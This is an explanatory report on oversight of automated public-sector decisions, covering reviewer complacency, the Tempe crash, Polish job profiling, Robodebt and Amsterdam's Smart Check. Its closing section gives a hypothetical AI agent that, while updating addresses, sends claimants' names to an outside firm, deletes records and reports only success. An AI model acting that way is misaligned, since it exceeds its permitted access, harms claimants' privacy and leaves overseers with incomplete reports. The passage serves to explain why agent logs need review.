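| No usable notice | The letter went to her old address | List holds with returned letters or no reply |
| Unlawful use of data | The system opened her medical file | Search the log for every similar access |
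| Unequal treatment | A friend in the same position received her payment | Compare similar claims, then compare groups |

The office also has to record complaints that it settles informally. If a caseworker lifts a hold as soon as the claimant calls, there may be no appeal on file, and the system's decision will look correct.

#### Overturn rates by group

The overturn rate is the share of appeals that succeed. It is easy to calculate, but it can differ between groups even when the system's holds are equally reliable for both. In the invented office, 40% of holds are wrong among young and older claimants alike. Suppose that young people appeal only when they are very sure of their case, and that the appeal panel always decides correctly:

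| | Under 30 | 30 and over |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | 250 | 125 |
| Wrong holds | 100 | 50 |
| Appeals by people wrongly held | 20 | 20 |
| Appeals by people rightly held | 3 | 15 |
| Appeals per hold | 9% | 28% |
| Overturn rate | 87% | 57% |

An analyst who read the overturn rate as an error rate would conclude that the system's holds were much less reliable for young people. Counting successful appeals would show no difference, with 20 in each group, although twice as many young people had wrongly lost their payments. The office should therefore publish the number of holds, the appeal rate and the overturn rate together. A low appeal rate with a high overturn rate suggests that many people with good cases are not appealing, so the office should check a random sample of that group's holds.

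#### When to start a wider review

If a complaint concerns a rule or a use of data that affected other people in the same way, that one complaint is enough to start a search of the log.

For errors that happen occasionally in any office, a count works better. If m appeals succeed for a given reason in an average month, and they arrive independently, the chance of exactly k in one month is:

chance of k = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

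Suppose that two appeals a month normally succeed because of outdated tax data. The chance of six or more in a month is then about 1.7%. An office with ten such reason codes makes 120 monthly checks a year, so a trigger of six would produce about two false alarms a year, and a trigger of seven would produce about one every two years. Two false alarms a year seems acceptable for noticing a real problem sooner.

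#### A route for staff

Caseworkers talk to many claimants, so they may notice when several describe the same problem. Technical staff may know what their managers asked a system to do. Boursorama's *Ni femmes, ni profils "exotiques"* (2026) reports that in October 2026, former employees of a start-up in Alsace accused it of using AI to help develop recruitment software that discriminated against women, older people and people of African origin. The company disputes the accusation.

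An office needs to hear such concerns while the staff who have them still work there. A caseworker should be able to mark a case as "possibly affecting others" in the software she already uses. The report should go to the independent reviewers as well as her manager, and she should get an answer by a fixed date. She shouldn't have to prove a pattern first, since the reviewers have the data to do that.

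### Harm that produces no complaint

People have to learn of a decision, understand that they can contest it and feel able to do so before they complain. Small differences at each step can add up. Suppose the benefits system wrongly holds 100 payments to long-settled residents and 100 to recent arrivals:

| | Settled residents | Recent arrivals |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong holds | 100 | 100 |
| Receive and understand the letter | 90 | 60 |
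| Also know that they can contest the hold | 72 | 30 |
| Complain | 36 | 9 |

The harm is equal, but settled residents make four times as many complaints. If the system doubles its wrong holds on recent arrivals to 200, the office can expect 18 complaints from them, still only half as many as from settled residents. An office that directs its reviewers to the group with the most complaints will send them to settled residents' cases, even though recent arrivals have twice as many wrong holds.

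Complaints are therefore good evidence of what can go wrong, but the office still needs a random sample to estimate how often it does.

The steps in the table depend partly on what people know. A household that CNAF checks learns about the check but may not know that a score led to it. A rejected job applicant may never learn that software read the application. The Défenseure des droits, France's independent defender of rights, has published a report on how much humans actually intervene in partly automated decisions and what the people affected are told about them. The most direct remedy is to tell people by letter, in plain language, that a system helped make the decision, why it was made and how to object.

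Published code and public registers of algorithms can also help, mainly by informing associations and journalists. A claimant who finds her city's system in a register still doesn't know whether it held her payment. Associations can make this information useful to her. In France, several run Espace de droits, a website with tools for appealing, requesting an explanation and obtaining one's own data. Associations can also complain on behalf of many people, as the Ligue des droits de l'Homme did for the drivers, so that nobody has to challenge a large organisation alone.

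An office can also ask claimants for their views before anything goes wrong. Amsterdam consulted its Participation Council, a committee of 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others, about Smart Check. The council's objections led the city to remove age and some other inputs from the model. In March 2022 the council also called for the experiment to stop, arguing that it was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but the city went ahead.

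## Checking whether the reviewers are doing the job

Reviewers may gradually stop reading closely or stop objecting, and their records then look much like those of reviewers who found nothing wrong. An office can therefore learn very little even when it draws a good sample and gives it to qualified people, so it has to test its reviewers as well as its system.

### The trouble with watching a machine

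*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) identified the basic difficulty in factories and aircraft cockpits. A company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working properly. Bainbridge, a psychologist, called this "an impossible task". If the controller weighs more information than the operator can, and does it faster, she can't check its decisions as they happen and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. But if the company installed the controller because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear why her judgement should prevail.

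In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* gives the example of a diagnostic system that is right in 90% of cases, overseen by doctors who are right in 80%. If each diagnosis is a yes or a no, and the system and the doctor make their mistakes independently, they will disagree in 26 cases out of 100, and the system will be right in 18 of those. A doctor who overruled it at every disagreement would reduce accuracy from 90% to 80%. She improves on the system only if she can tell which disagreements are among the eight where she is right.

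The argument is weaker for later reviewers, who have more time and also check things the system was never better at, such as whether a use of data was lawful. But several of Bainbridge's other observations still apply to them. She cites research from 1950 showing that even highly motivated people lose attention after about half an hour of watching a display on which little happens. Reading files is more active than watching a dial, so half an hour is not an exact limit for reviewers, but someone who finds one unfair decision in 100 files has a similar problem staying attentive.

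Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Reviewers can likewise tick "checked for discrimination" on a form without checking. Skills also fade without use. Bainbridge reports a worry that automated plants were relying on operators who had learned the work by hand, and that their successors would lack this experience. A benefits office could face the same problem when its older caseworkers retire. Having reviewers decide each claim before they see the system's result, as suggested earlier, could delay this loss of skill.

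### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes what the employee did and how Uber supervised her.

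The car's software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never identified her as a pedestrian. It recognised that a collision was imminent only 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to prevent it with the braking Uber allowed. Uber had designed the software to leave such emergencies to the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. The operator had spent nearly a third of the trip looking down, once for 26.5 seconds, and looked up about a second before the crash. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react, probably enough to avoid the collision or make it less severe.

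The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. The operator had completed the same route 73 times in self-driving mode, and the NTSB cites research showing that people get worse at noticing failures as failures become rarer.

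Uber had removed other protections. About five months earlier, it had stopped putting a second employee in each car, which allowed it to run more cars. It also switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations.

Each of Uber's test cars had a camera pointed at the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on phones, and Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. Uber kept records only of the spot checks that found an infraction, so it couldn't document how often it made checks or what share of them found one. Most checks also followed a report of a possible infraction, so even a full count would not have shown how common infractions were among all operators.

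The operator in the crash had never received a reprimand, and she had earned a performance reward in the last quarter of 2017 for professionalism, collaboration and initiative. None of these criteria measured whether she watched the road. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had looked at her recordings before the crash, so her clean record did little to show that she had been paying attention.

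Uber later put a second person back in the car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds and sends a report to the supervisor. A reviewing office can check its reviewers without cameras by having someone re-read a random sample of each reviewer's ordinary work, unannounced, and record every check, whether or not it finds a problem.

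### Why Polish counsellors rarely changed the result

From 2014 to 2019, job centres in Poland used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles. The software scored 24 answers, eight taken from existing records and 16 entered by a counsellor after an interview. About a third of people were assigned the third profile, which excluded them from most forms of help. They had no right of appeal, but the counsellor could change the profile.

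Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska's *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that counsellors changed the result in 0.58% of cases, although 49.3% of counsellors had done so at least once. The average counsellor was responsible for 234 unemployed people, so at that rate she would have changed the result for one or two of them.

To change a profile, counsellors had to type a justification, and they saw an on-screen warning that the system registered every change. The ministry could see the changes. Counsellors also had little time to form their own view. In December 2014 the average interview lasted 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds for each question they had to answer. The EDPS adds that some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above, and that counsellors lacked training and clear guidelines on when to intervene.

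The training material also told counsellors they could change a profile when a person's attitude didn't seem to match their answers. This presented the override mainly as a way to catch unemployed people who were gaming the system, rather than a way to correct the system's mistakes.

The low rate did not mean that the job centres were satisfied. In an official evaluation reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*, 44% of them called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. (A useless profile is not necessarily a wrong one, so this doesn't give an error rate.)

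Counsellors could also influence the score in ways that didn't count as changes to the profile. The list of obstacles to finding work had no entry for homelessness, so some ticked "too much competition" or a lack of job-seeking skills instead. Human judgement could also make things worse for the jobseeker. At one job centre, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska heard that homeless people were put in the third profile whatever their score.

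*How context matters* (2025), a study of the same system, criticises earlier research on oversight for concentrating on the limits of human thinking. It finds that policy, the organisation, professional norms and the technology also shape what frontline staff do. The Polish evidence supports this, since fear of the ministry and five-minute interviews would have discouraged even counsellors who distrusted the software from making changes, and training on automation bias would not have solved either problem.

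Poland's Human Rights Commissioner referred the system to the Constitutional Court, mainly because parliament had not set out in law which data the system could use. The government later decided to scrap it.

### Signs that review has become a formality

Targets can do as much damage as a heavy caseload. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, management rewarded the volume of debt notices over their accuracy, and the EDPS reports that many employees processed them without proper review. The causes of poor review leave different traces, so an office can look for each of them:

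| Problem | Sign | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fading attention | Objections become rarer late in a session | Shuffle the files, then compare the first hour with the last |
| Too many cases | Long and short files take the same time | Time a few careful readings for comparison |
| Fear of blame | Reviewers object in private but not on the record | Have them re-read copies anonymously |
| Pressure from managers | Objections fall after an instruction, or differ sharply between similar offices | Read the instructions and interview staff alone |
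| Lost skills | Decisions made without the system get worse | Set old cases whose correct result is known |

Shuffling the files makes unfair decisions equally likely at the start and end of a session. If a reviewer then objects less often as the session goes on, the reviewer is probably judging the files differently.

### What override rates, reading times and agreement can hide

A low override rate may mean that the system is good or that the reviewers are passive. Suppose two offices each use a system to make 10,000 decisions, and reviewers in each office correctly reverse 60 of them, an override rate of 0.6%. In the first office, the system got 100 decisions wrong, so 40 errors remain. In the second, it got 1,200 wrong, so 1,140 remain. A target for overrides would not help, because reviewers could meet it by reversing correct decisions.

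The objection rate is more useful for comparing reviewers who receive files at random. If most of them object to about 2% of decisions, one who objects to none in 300 is almost certainly working differently, since a reviewer with a 2% rate would do that only about once in 430 times. To find out who is right, someone has to re-examine a random sample of the decisions each reviewer accepted, along with those they objected to.

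Reading time can help identify reviews that were too quick, but it can't confirm that a reviewer read the file. If a careful reader needs 15 minutes for a file and the log shows two, the reviewer probably didn't read it properly. But a file that stayed open for 15 minutes may have been on the screen while she was at lunch. Experienced reviewers are also faster and know which pages they can skip. If the office sets a minimum time, reviewers will learn to leave files open until it has passed.

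Agreement between two independent reviewers sounds more convincing than it is, because most decisions are fair and both will accept most of them. Suppose each reads the same 200 files and objects to 10, but they have only four objections in common. They agree on 188 files, or 94%. If they had objected at random, they would still have agreed on about 90.5%:

chance agreement = 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905

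Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.905) / 0.095 = 0.37

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so 0.37 is much less impressive than 94%. Even a high kappa doesn't prove that the reviewers are right, because they may all miss the same problems.

Low agreement can also result from an unclear standard. Johann Laux, who leads a research project on human oversight, gave an example on an Oxford Internet Institute podcast in February 2026. A hiring system recommends four of ten men and three of ten women. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, below a limit of 80%, but a reviewer may still think the difference is fair. If her colleague disagrees, the office needs to decide how strictly to apply the limit before it can judge either of them.

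### Slipping known faults into the queue

The most direct test is to add cases the office already knows are faulty and count how many the reviewer catches. Otherwise her misses are hard to find. The reviewers described earlier, who catch 60% of unfair decisions, accept 9,445 of the 10,000 decisions they read, including 40 unfair ones. A second team would have to re-read about 236 accepted decisions to find one miss.

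Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted cases, or 60%. With so few cases, her true rate could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard method for small samples, gives the 95% range:

range = (p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.6, n is 20 and z is 1.96. The range is centred on 58.4% with a margin of 19.7 points, so it runs from about 39% to 78%. She may be missing anywhere from about a fifth to about three fifths of such faults.

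If she catches only eight of the next 20, her score falls from 60% to 40%. That drop is only about 1.3 standard errors and could easily be chance, so it would be unfair to discipline her for it. The office can estimate the catch rate of the whole team more precisely. If five reviewers together catch 60 of 100 planted cases, the range narrows to between 50% and 69%.

The kinds of fault she misses may matter more than the total. She might have caught all eight cases with wrong income data but only four of the 12 in which the system opened a file unlawfully. That would be a good reason to train her in data protection law. The office should also plant difficult cases it knows to be sound, because a reviewer who objects to everything will catch all 20 faulty cases.

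Planted cases can mislead because they contain only faults that somebody already knows about, and invented faults are often more obvious than real ones. Copies of real decisions that were overturned on appeal, with the names changed, are more realistic. Reviewers may also learn to recognise planted cases, for instance because the claimant's number is out of sequence.

Planted faulty files also change the work they are supposed to measure. If a reviewer reads 400 files a month and 1% are unfair, adding 20 faulty ones raises the share to nearly 6%. She may start to expect faults and object more readily, so her score would overstate how well she does in an ordinary month. Bainbridge gave a related warning that artificially increasing the number of computer failures in a factory would make operators distrust the computer. Adding two faulty files a month raises the share only to 1.5%, but the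 office then needs ten months to collect 20 results. That delay seems reasonable, particularly if the office pools the team's results in the meantime.

Reviewers who study totals need a different test. The office can give them a copy of its data with an artificial gap added between two groups, and see whether they find it. In every such test, the office has to keep the invented cases out of its real statistics and make sure nobody acts on them.

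### When oversight makes a bad system acceptable

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that they could do harm. The evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight the policies require. By assuming that people can, the policies allow governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms without dealing with the faults. They also give the public a false sense of security and let agencies and their suppliers escape responsibility. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) uses Bainbridge's definition of an irony as a solution that makes the problem bigger, and human oversight would fit that definition on Green's account.

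Human review may give people a false sense of security. In-Mind reports strong evidence that people are more willing to accept AI when a person is involved, but only limited evidence that the person reduces the risk. A claimant who hears that "a caseworker supervises every decision" may decide not to appeal.

Reviewers can also take the blame for a machine's failure. Laux cites Madeleine Elish's term for such a person, "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. One of Laux's examples is the operator in Tempe. Laux doesn't excuse her, but asks why Uber let her have a phone in the car and gave her such a boring job. The NTSB's findings support holding both responsible, since an attentive operator could probably have prevented the death and Uber had good reason to expect that operators would not stay attentive.

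Green's claim about human ability is probably too broad when applied to review after release, but the objection about legitimacy doesn't depend on that claim. In Poland, counsellors had formal power to correct the profile, but the ministry's software discouraged them from using it.

Under Green's proposal, before an agency could rely on human oversight, it would have to justify using the algorithm at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. It would then need democratic approval. For the benefits office, the city council could require reviewers to catch at least half of a set of planted faults, judged by the lower end of the 95% range. Catching 12 out of 20 would fail, but 60 out of 100 would just pass because the larger sample gives a narrower range.

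A test before adoption has the same weakness as other testing before release. Polish counsellors might have done well in a test that gave them an hour for each interview, with no ministry watching. The office therefore has to repeat the test on the working system, with normal caseloads and managers. Setting a standard only for automated decisions is also risky. If the system fails, the work may go back to caseworkers who are biased too, as it did in Amsterdam, so the council should ask for the same evidence about the old procedure.

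Gaube and colleagues propose judging oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They distinguish three things oversight can achieve, from least to most demanding: taking over safely when the system fails, detecting its errors, and getting better results than either the person or the system would alone. Planted cases measure only error detection. A reviewer might catch most planted cases and still achieve little, because her manager ignores her reports or she also reverses many sound decisions.

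An office that reviews a random sample can measure the harm more directly, because the decisions nobody reviewed form a comparison group. In the invented benefits office, 40% of holds are wrong. Suppose reviewers read 300 holds, of which 120 are wrong, and get 72 of those lifted. The 48 wrong holds still in force are 16% of the holds they read, compared with 40% of the holds nobody reviewed. To get these figures, investigators would have to check a sample from both groups without knowing which holds the reviewers had read. They would also have to count any sound holds that the reviewers lifted by mistake.

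Laux also wants researchers to test whether overseers follow their instructions, but concedes that this is slow and expensive compared with a checklist. According to Laux, the International Organization for Standardization was still far from finishing its standard on human oversight in February 2026.

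## Acting on a finding: stopping, correcting and compensating

Suppose the reviewers in the benefits office discover that the system counts some wages twice. When an employer appears as "Jansen Ltd" on a payslip and "Jansen Limited" in the tax data, the system treats these as two jobs, finds a mismatch and holds the payment. The discovery doesn't help claimants until somebody changes the system, and people who have already lost their rent money may not get it back unless somebody looks for them.

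The office has eight things to do, some of them at the same time:

1. Confirm the finding. A second reviewer checks a few cases against the original payslips, which should take a day or two.
2. Estimate how many people the fault affects. Technical staff search the log for pairs of nearly identical employers. If a search can't find them, a random sample gives a range. For example, 12 affected cases among 300 holds suggest that the fault affects between 230 and 690 of every 10,000.
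3. Decide whether to pause the system, limit it or keep it running.
4. Trace the cause by running old cases through each stored version until the fault appears. Staff should keep an unaltered copy of the faulty version.
5. Reopen every affected decision, including those of people who never complained.
6. Tell the people harmed what went wrong and what they will receive, and give them a telephone number.
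7. Pay what the office owes them, with interest and any costs that followed, such as late fees.
8. Retest the corrected system on live cases, and add the duplicated employer to the tests that every new version must pass.

The office can release a payment as soon as it knows that the hold was wrong, even if it doesn't yet know the cause.

Reopening decisions is harder when the finding is a disparity. In the invented office, the system wrongly held 100 of 800 sound claims from people under 30. At the older group's error rate, it would have held about 44. The disparity therefore accounts for about 56 wrong holds, but nobody can identify which ones. The office has to re-examine all 250 holds on claimants under 30 and should repay everyone whose claim was wrongly held.

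### What delay costs

The number of people a fault can harm depends on how often reviewers look and how quickly the office responds:

people harmed = wrongful decisions per day × (days between reviews + days to act)

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions a day and develops a fault that makes 2% of them wrongful, harming 20 people a day. Reviewers check the system every 30 days, and the office needs another 14 days to act. If the fault begins just after a review, it harms 20 × 44 = 880 people. If it begins at a random time, it harms 580 people on average.

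Both figures hold only if each wrongful decision affects a different person and reviewers recognise the fault at the first review after it begins. If reviewers have a 50% chance of recognising it at each review, a fault that begins just after a review will harm 1,480 people on average.

| Days between reviews | Days to act | Most people harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 14 | 880 |
| 7 | 14 | 420 |
| 30 | 1 | 620 |
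| 7 | 1 | 160 |

An office that relies on monthly review accepts that a single fault may harm up to 880 people before it acts. That is acceptable only if the office can put things right afterwards. The harm must be reversible, as when the city wrongly refuses a discount on a bus pass and can grant it later. It must also develop slowly compared with the 44 days. A tenant who misses two rent payments may face eviction, so monthly review is too slow for rent money even though the city can repay it. Finally, money must be able to make up for any remaining harm, and the office must be able to find the people it owes.

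If a decision fails any of these conditions, a person should normally approve it before it takes effect. The system could still pay claims by itself and propose only the holds for approval. With 150 proposed holds a day and ten minutes for each, approval would take 25 hours of work a day, enough to occupy three to four full-time caseworkers. They would need enough time and independence to reject a hold, which the Polish job counsellors lacked.

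If the office can't provide that, it shouldn't use the system for such decisions. It also shouldn't use a system whose decisions have no legal basis, because a caseworker's signature doesn't make an unlawful debt lawful.

### Fixing the level for a pause in advance

After a bad result, the people who built the system can find reasons to wait, such as a small sample or a correction that is nearly ready. Some of these reasons will be good, but it is hard to judge them fairly when a budget or a reputation depends on the answer. The office should therefore decide, before it knows the result, what would trigger a pause.

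It doesn't need to be certain that a fault exists. A pause is worthwhile if:

chance that the finding is right × daily harm if it is right > daily cost of pausing

Suppose 20 wrongful holds a day each cost a claimant €300 in late fees and borrowing, a total of €6,000. Without automatic holds, the city would lose €1,500 a day in faulty payments it couldn't recover. The city should then pause the automatic holds if the finding has more than a 25% chance of being right. An office that waits for the usual statistical standard of proof could go on harming people long after a pause became the better choice. The estimate of harm will be rough, and if anything it should give more weight to a claimant's losses than to the city's.

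The benefits office might adopt these rules:

| Finding | Response | Time limit |
|---|---|---|
| The system used data it had no right to open | Stop that use | Same day |
| The whole range for a gap between groups is above the accepted limit | Let the system only propose holds, for a caseworker to approve | 2 working days |
| The range includes the limit | Keep the system running and check more cases | 30 days to reach a decision |
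| A tribunal rules that the method is unlawful | Stop using the method, at least until a higher court decides | 14 days |

A complete stop is often unnecessary. In a medical example from Gaube and colleagues, a committee limits an AI tool to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead suspends it for the conditions where it fails and reports the problem to the vendor. Gaube and colleagues distinguish responses set in advance from those people work out on the spot. An office needs both, because responses set in advance won't cover every fault, so reviewers should be able to call for a pause even when no rule requires one.

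The office must also be able to work without the system. If it has dismissed the caseworkers who used to check claims, pausing the system may stop everyone's payments. A one-day practice run without the system would reveal this.

The power to pause should belong to someone whose budget and career don't depend on the system. One arrangement would let the lead reviewer pause it for ten working days on her own authority. Only the head of the department could restart it, and would have to publish the reasons. The system would stay paused until then. In Amsterdam, an elected official, not the project team, decided to stop the Smart Check pilot. The Pulitzer Center reports that he later told the council he would have found it "very difficult to justify" an algorithm with enormous bias.

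### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows what can happen when the people who find a fault can't stop the system. The scheme used simple arithmetic, not AI, to claim money back from welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, reported on it in July 2023. This account relies mainly on the Commission's own overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

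Officials at the Department of Human Services, which administered benefits, conceived the scheme. The government expected the budget package that contained it to save A$1.7 billion over five years. Previously, staff had examined about 20,000 files a year in which a person's declared income differed from tax records, and had asked employers for details where necessary. Robodebt removed most of this work:

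1. The system compared the income an employer had reported to the tax office with the income the person had declared each fortnight.
2. If they differed, the department told the person to explain the difference online.
3. If the person didn't reply, couldn't explain it or simply confirmed the employer's total, the system spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, often a whole year.
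4. Wherever the average was more than the person could earn without losing benefit, the system recorded an overpayment. It could also add a 10% penalty.
5. The department took the money from benefits or tax refunds, or sent debt collectors.

A woman might earn A$1,200 a fortnight for half a year, then lose her job and receive benefit for the other half, correctly declaring no income. Her employer would report A$15,600 for the year, which averages A$600 a fortnight. If benefit fell by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, a simplification of the real rules, the system would calculate an overpayment of A$225 for each of the 13 fortnights she received benefit. It would bill her A$2,925, or about A$3,218 with the penalty, although she owed nothing.

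The debts were unlawful because the law based benefits on a person's actual income in each fortnight, which an average doesn't prove. Averaging could be legitimate with other evidence, for example if the person confirmed that their income had been regular, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips that were five years old, though the department's website had told them to keep payslips for six months.

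#### What people had already found

Several groups found the central fault long before the scheme ended. The 95% figure in the table comes from the Attorney-General's Department, and the front-line worker's warning comes from The Canberra Times.

| When | Finding | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Government lawyers warned that averaging might not be consistent with the law | The proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging |
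| 2014 | The department's own analysis found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from debts calculated by hand | Work on the scheme continued |
| January 2017 | Colleen Taylor, a front-line worker, told the head of the department that she was "being misled" about the scheme | The scheme continued |
| From 2016 | Tribunal members ruled against debts based on averaging | The department corrected those debts and kept averaging |
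| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said that the method was not permissible | Nobody had the advice put into final form or acted on it |

The tribunal had the most authority of these. Tribunal member Terry Carney gave the first of five rulings against Robodebt on 8 March 2017. According to a minister's speech in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, the Commission counted at least 424 cases in which the tribunal objected to averaging. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that another 114 decisions accepted it, but that the Commission found they hadn't considered the relevant law.

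The department could appeal rulings it disagreed with to a higher level of the tribunal. Instead, it treated each ruling as a problem with one person's debt. This was easier because the tribunal didn't publish its lower-level decisions.

The manager of the appeals branch admitted that she hadn't read the key ruling. She told the Commission that a branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year, according to The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023). Divided among the staff, that is about 33 decisions each per year, though they had other work too. If they had recorded a reason code for each lost case, the repeated objection to averaging would have stood out.

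#### Why it went on

Front-line staff could warn their managers, and the tribunal could cancel one person's debt, but neither could end the scheme. The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, could only report and recommend. Officials gave the Ombudsman an untrue explanation of the 2014 legal advice, and the Ombudsman's April 2017 report didn't question whether averaging was lawful. Ministers then cited the report as proof that averaging was lawful.

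Ministers and department heads had the power to stop Robodebt, but they had promised savings from it. By January 2017, newspapers were running many stories about false debts. The Commission concluded that the government should have abandoned or drastically revised the scheme then, but the government instead attacked its critics in the media.

Under the existing rules for dealing with the tribunal's decisions, Human Services was supposed to refer significant errors of law to the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy. When it failed to refer them, averaging continued. A rule that stopped the method unless the department appealed would have ended averaging even if officials did nothing. Officials willing to mislead the Ombudsman might have evaded that rule too, so the tribunal would also have had to publish its rulings to let outsiders see when the time limit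 for an appeal had passed.

Two court cases ended the practice. In the first, the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. During the second, the government's senior legal adviser said that averages alone couldn't establish a debt. On 19 November 2019, the minister announced that the government would stop relying on averages alone, and the Federal Court soon declared that they were insufficient. The announcement came 986 days after Carney's first ruling, compared with the 14 days allowed in the calculation above.

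An official taskforce later found that 12 current and former public servants had broken their code of conduct 97 times, according to SBS News' *Human services officials breached code of conduct over robodebt, taskforce finds*. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider giving a public body the power to monitor and audit automated decisions. The recommendation doesn't include a power to stop them, so the body could end up in the same position as the Ombudsman. The Commission also proposed that the department identify important tribunal rulings, show them to senior officials, and generally not pursue a debt while the person is disputing it.

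#### Refunds and compensation

In 2020 the government agreed to refund A$746 million to about 381,000 people and to write off A$1.751 billion in debts. Most refunds arrived towards the end of that year, according to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*. An initial class action added A$112 million, which the agency paid in September 2022, 15 months after the court approved the settlement. Like interest, these payments were larger for people who had repaid more and waited longer for their refund.

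Interest on a refund makes up for the loss of money, but not for months of fear or for going without food. The New Daily reports that several people took their own lives while the government was pursuing them for false debts. A demand for money may therefore cause harm that the government can't reverse, even if it can refund the money.

The first settlement also didn't take account of evidence that the Commission later uncovered. On 23 June 2026, the Federal Court approved another A$475 million for about 125,000 people, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). That is an average of A$3,800 each. Parliament passed a bill in September to protect the payments, and AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* says people should receive them before the end of 2026. Some will have waited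 ten years since the department first demanded money from them.

Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* states that only people who registered by 15 May 2026 could qualify. About a third as many people registered as received refunds. The two groups may not match exactly, but the difference suggests that requiring registration leaves many people out. An office that knows whom it harmed should pay them without waiting for them to apply.

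Commissioner Catherine Holmes thought a compensation scheme would be too complex and preferred to raise welfare payments generally. According to SBS News, one welfare group objected that this was no substitute for compensation. The objection seems right, since higher payments don't help people who have stopped claiming them.

### Whether the old process was any better

Stopping a biased system may bring back a biased human process, as it did in Amsterdam. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the city's system, Smart Check, told reporters for a story published by the Pulitzer Center that going back to the caseworkers was "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff, whose bias nobody had tried to correct systematically. Chen also argued that improvement requires trial and error, and therefore some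 mistakes.

The critics knew the old process was flawed. Anke van der Vliet of the city's Participation Council said her group had always called it discriminatory, but she didn't think this justified a second discriminatory process. Elisabeth IJmker, a city councillor, asked whether the money could have paid for more staff to have personal contact with residents. Hans de Zwart, the digital rights advocate, questioned whether a government may use data about past behaviour to judge what its citizens will do, a more basic objection that lower error rates would not answer.

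The supporters are right that a fair decision requires figures for both processes, but those figures have to include the total harm as well as the gap between groups. Suppose caseworkers wrongly investigate 30 of every 1,000 women and 20 of every 1,000 men, while a system wrongly investigates 44 women and 40 men. The gap shrinks from 50% to 10%, yet the system harms more people of both sexes. Something similar may have happened in Amsterdam, because the model flagged too many people. Stopping it was therefore justified, but the caseworkers' bias should also have been corrected.

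Robodebt is an easier case. At its height it sent out 20,000 notices a week, and staff had previously taken a year to review that many files. Even if those staff had been biased, they couldn't have harmed people on that scale. An unlawful system also can't be justified by comparing it with the process it replaced.

An office can keep the comparison up to date by sending a random 5% of cases to caseworkers who don't see the system's result. With 1,000 decisions a day, that gives about 1,500 cases a month. The investigators who check the results shouldn't know whether a person or the system made the decision. The caseworkers would also stay in practice, which would make it easier to pause the system.

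The city can also choose a different task for the system. De Zwart suggested an algorithm that looks for people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. If it made a mistake, someone would receive an unnecessary letter, and a monthly review would be soon enough to correct it.

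## Overseeing AI agents that act faster than people can read

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser, code or email. Suppose the benefits office asks one to clear a backlog of 400 address changes. The agent opens files, edits records and writes to claimants, and a few hours later it correctly reports that all 400 addresses are up to date. But along the way it emailed a list of claimants' names to an outside company to check the postcodes. It also deleted the old addresses, which reviewers needed to trace missing letters.

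A reviewer who checks only the result will find nothing wrong, because both faults happened midway. To find them, someone has to read the log of what the agent did. Knowing what to look for is also hard. The system that holds payments can only hold or pay, so the office can list most of the ways it might go wrong. But Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that nobody can list every sequence of an agent's actions in advance, because developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions. Testing long sequences also costs far more than testing single answers.

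### One reviewer and 50,000 actions

Suppose the office's agents take 50,000 actions a day, and a reviewer reads one every 20 seconds for six hours:

actions read = 6 × 3,600 / 20 = 1,080, or about 2% of the total

The office would need 47 such reviewers to read everything, and 20 seconds is very little time for each action.

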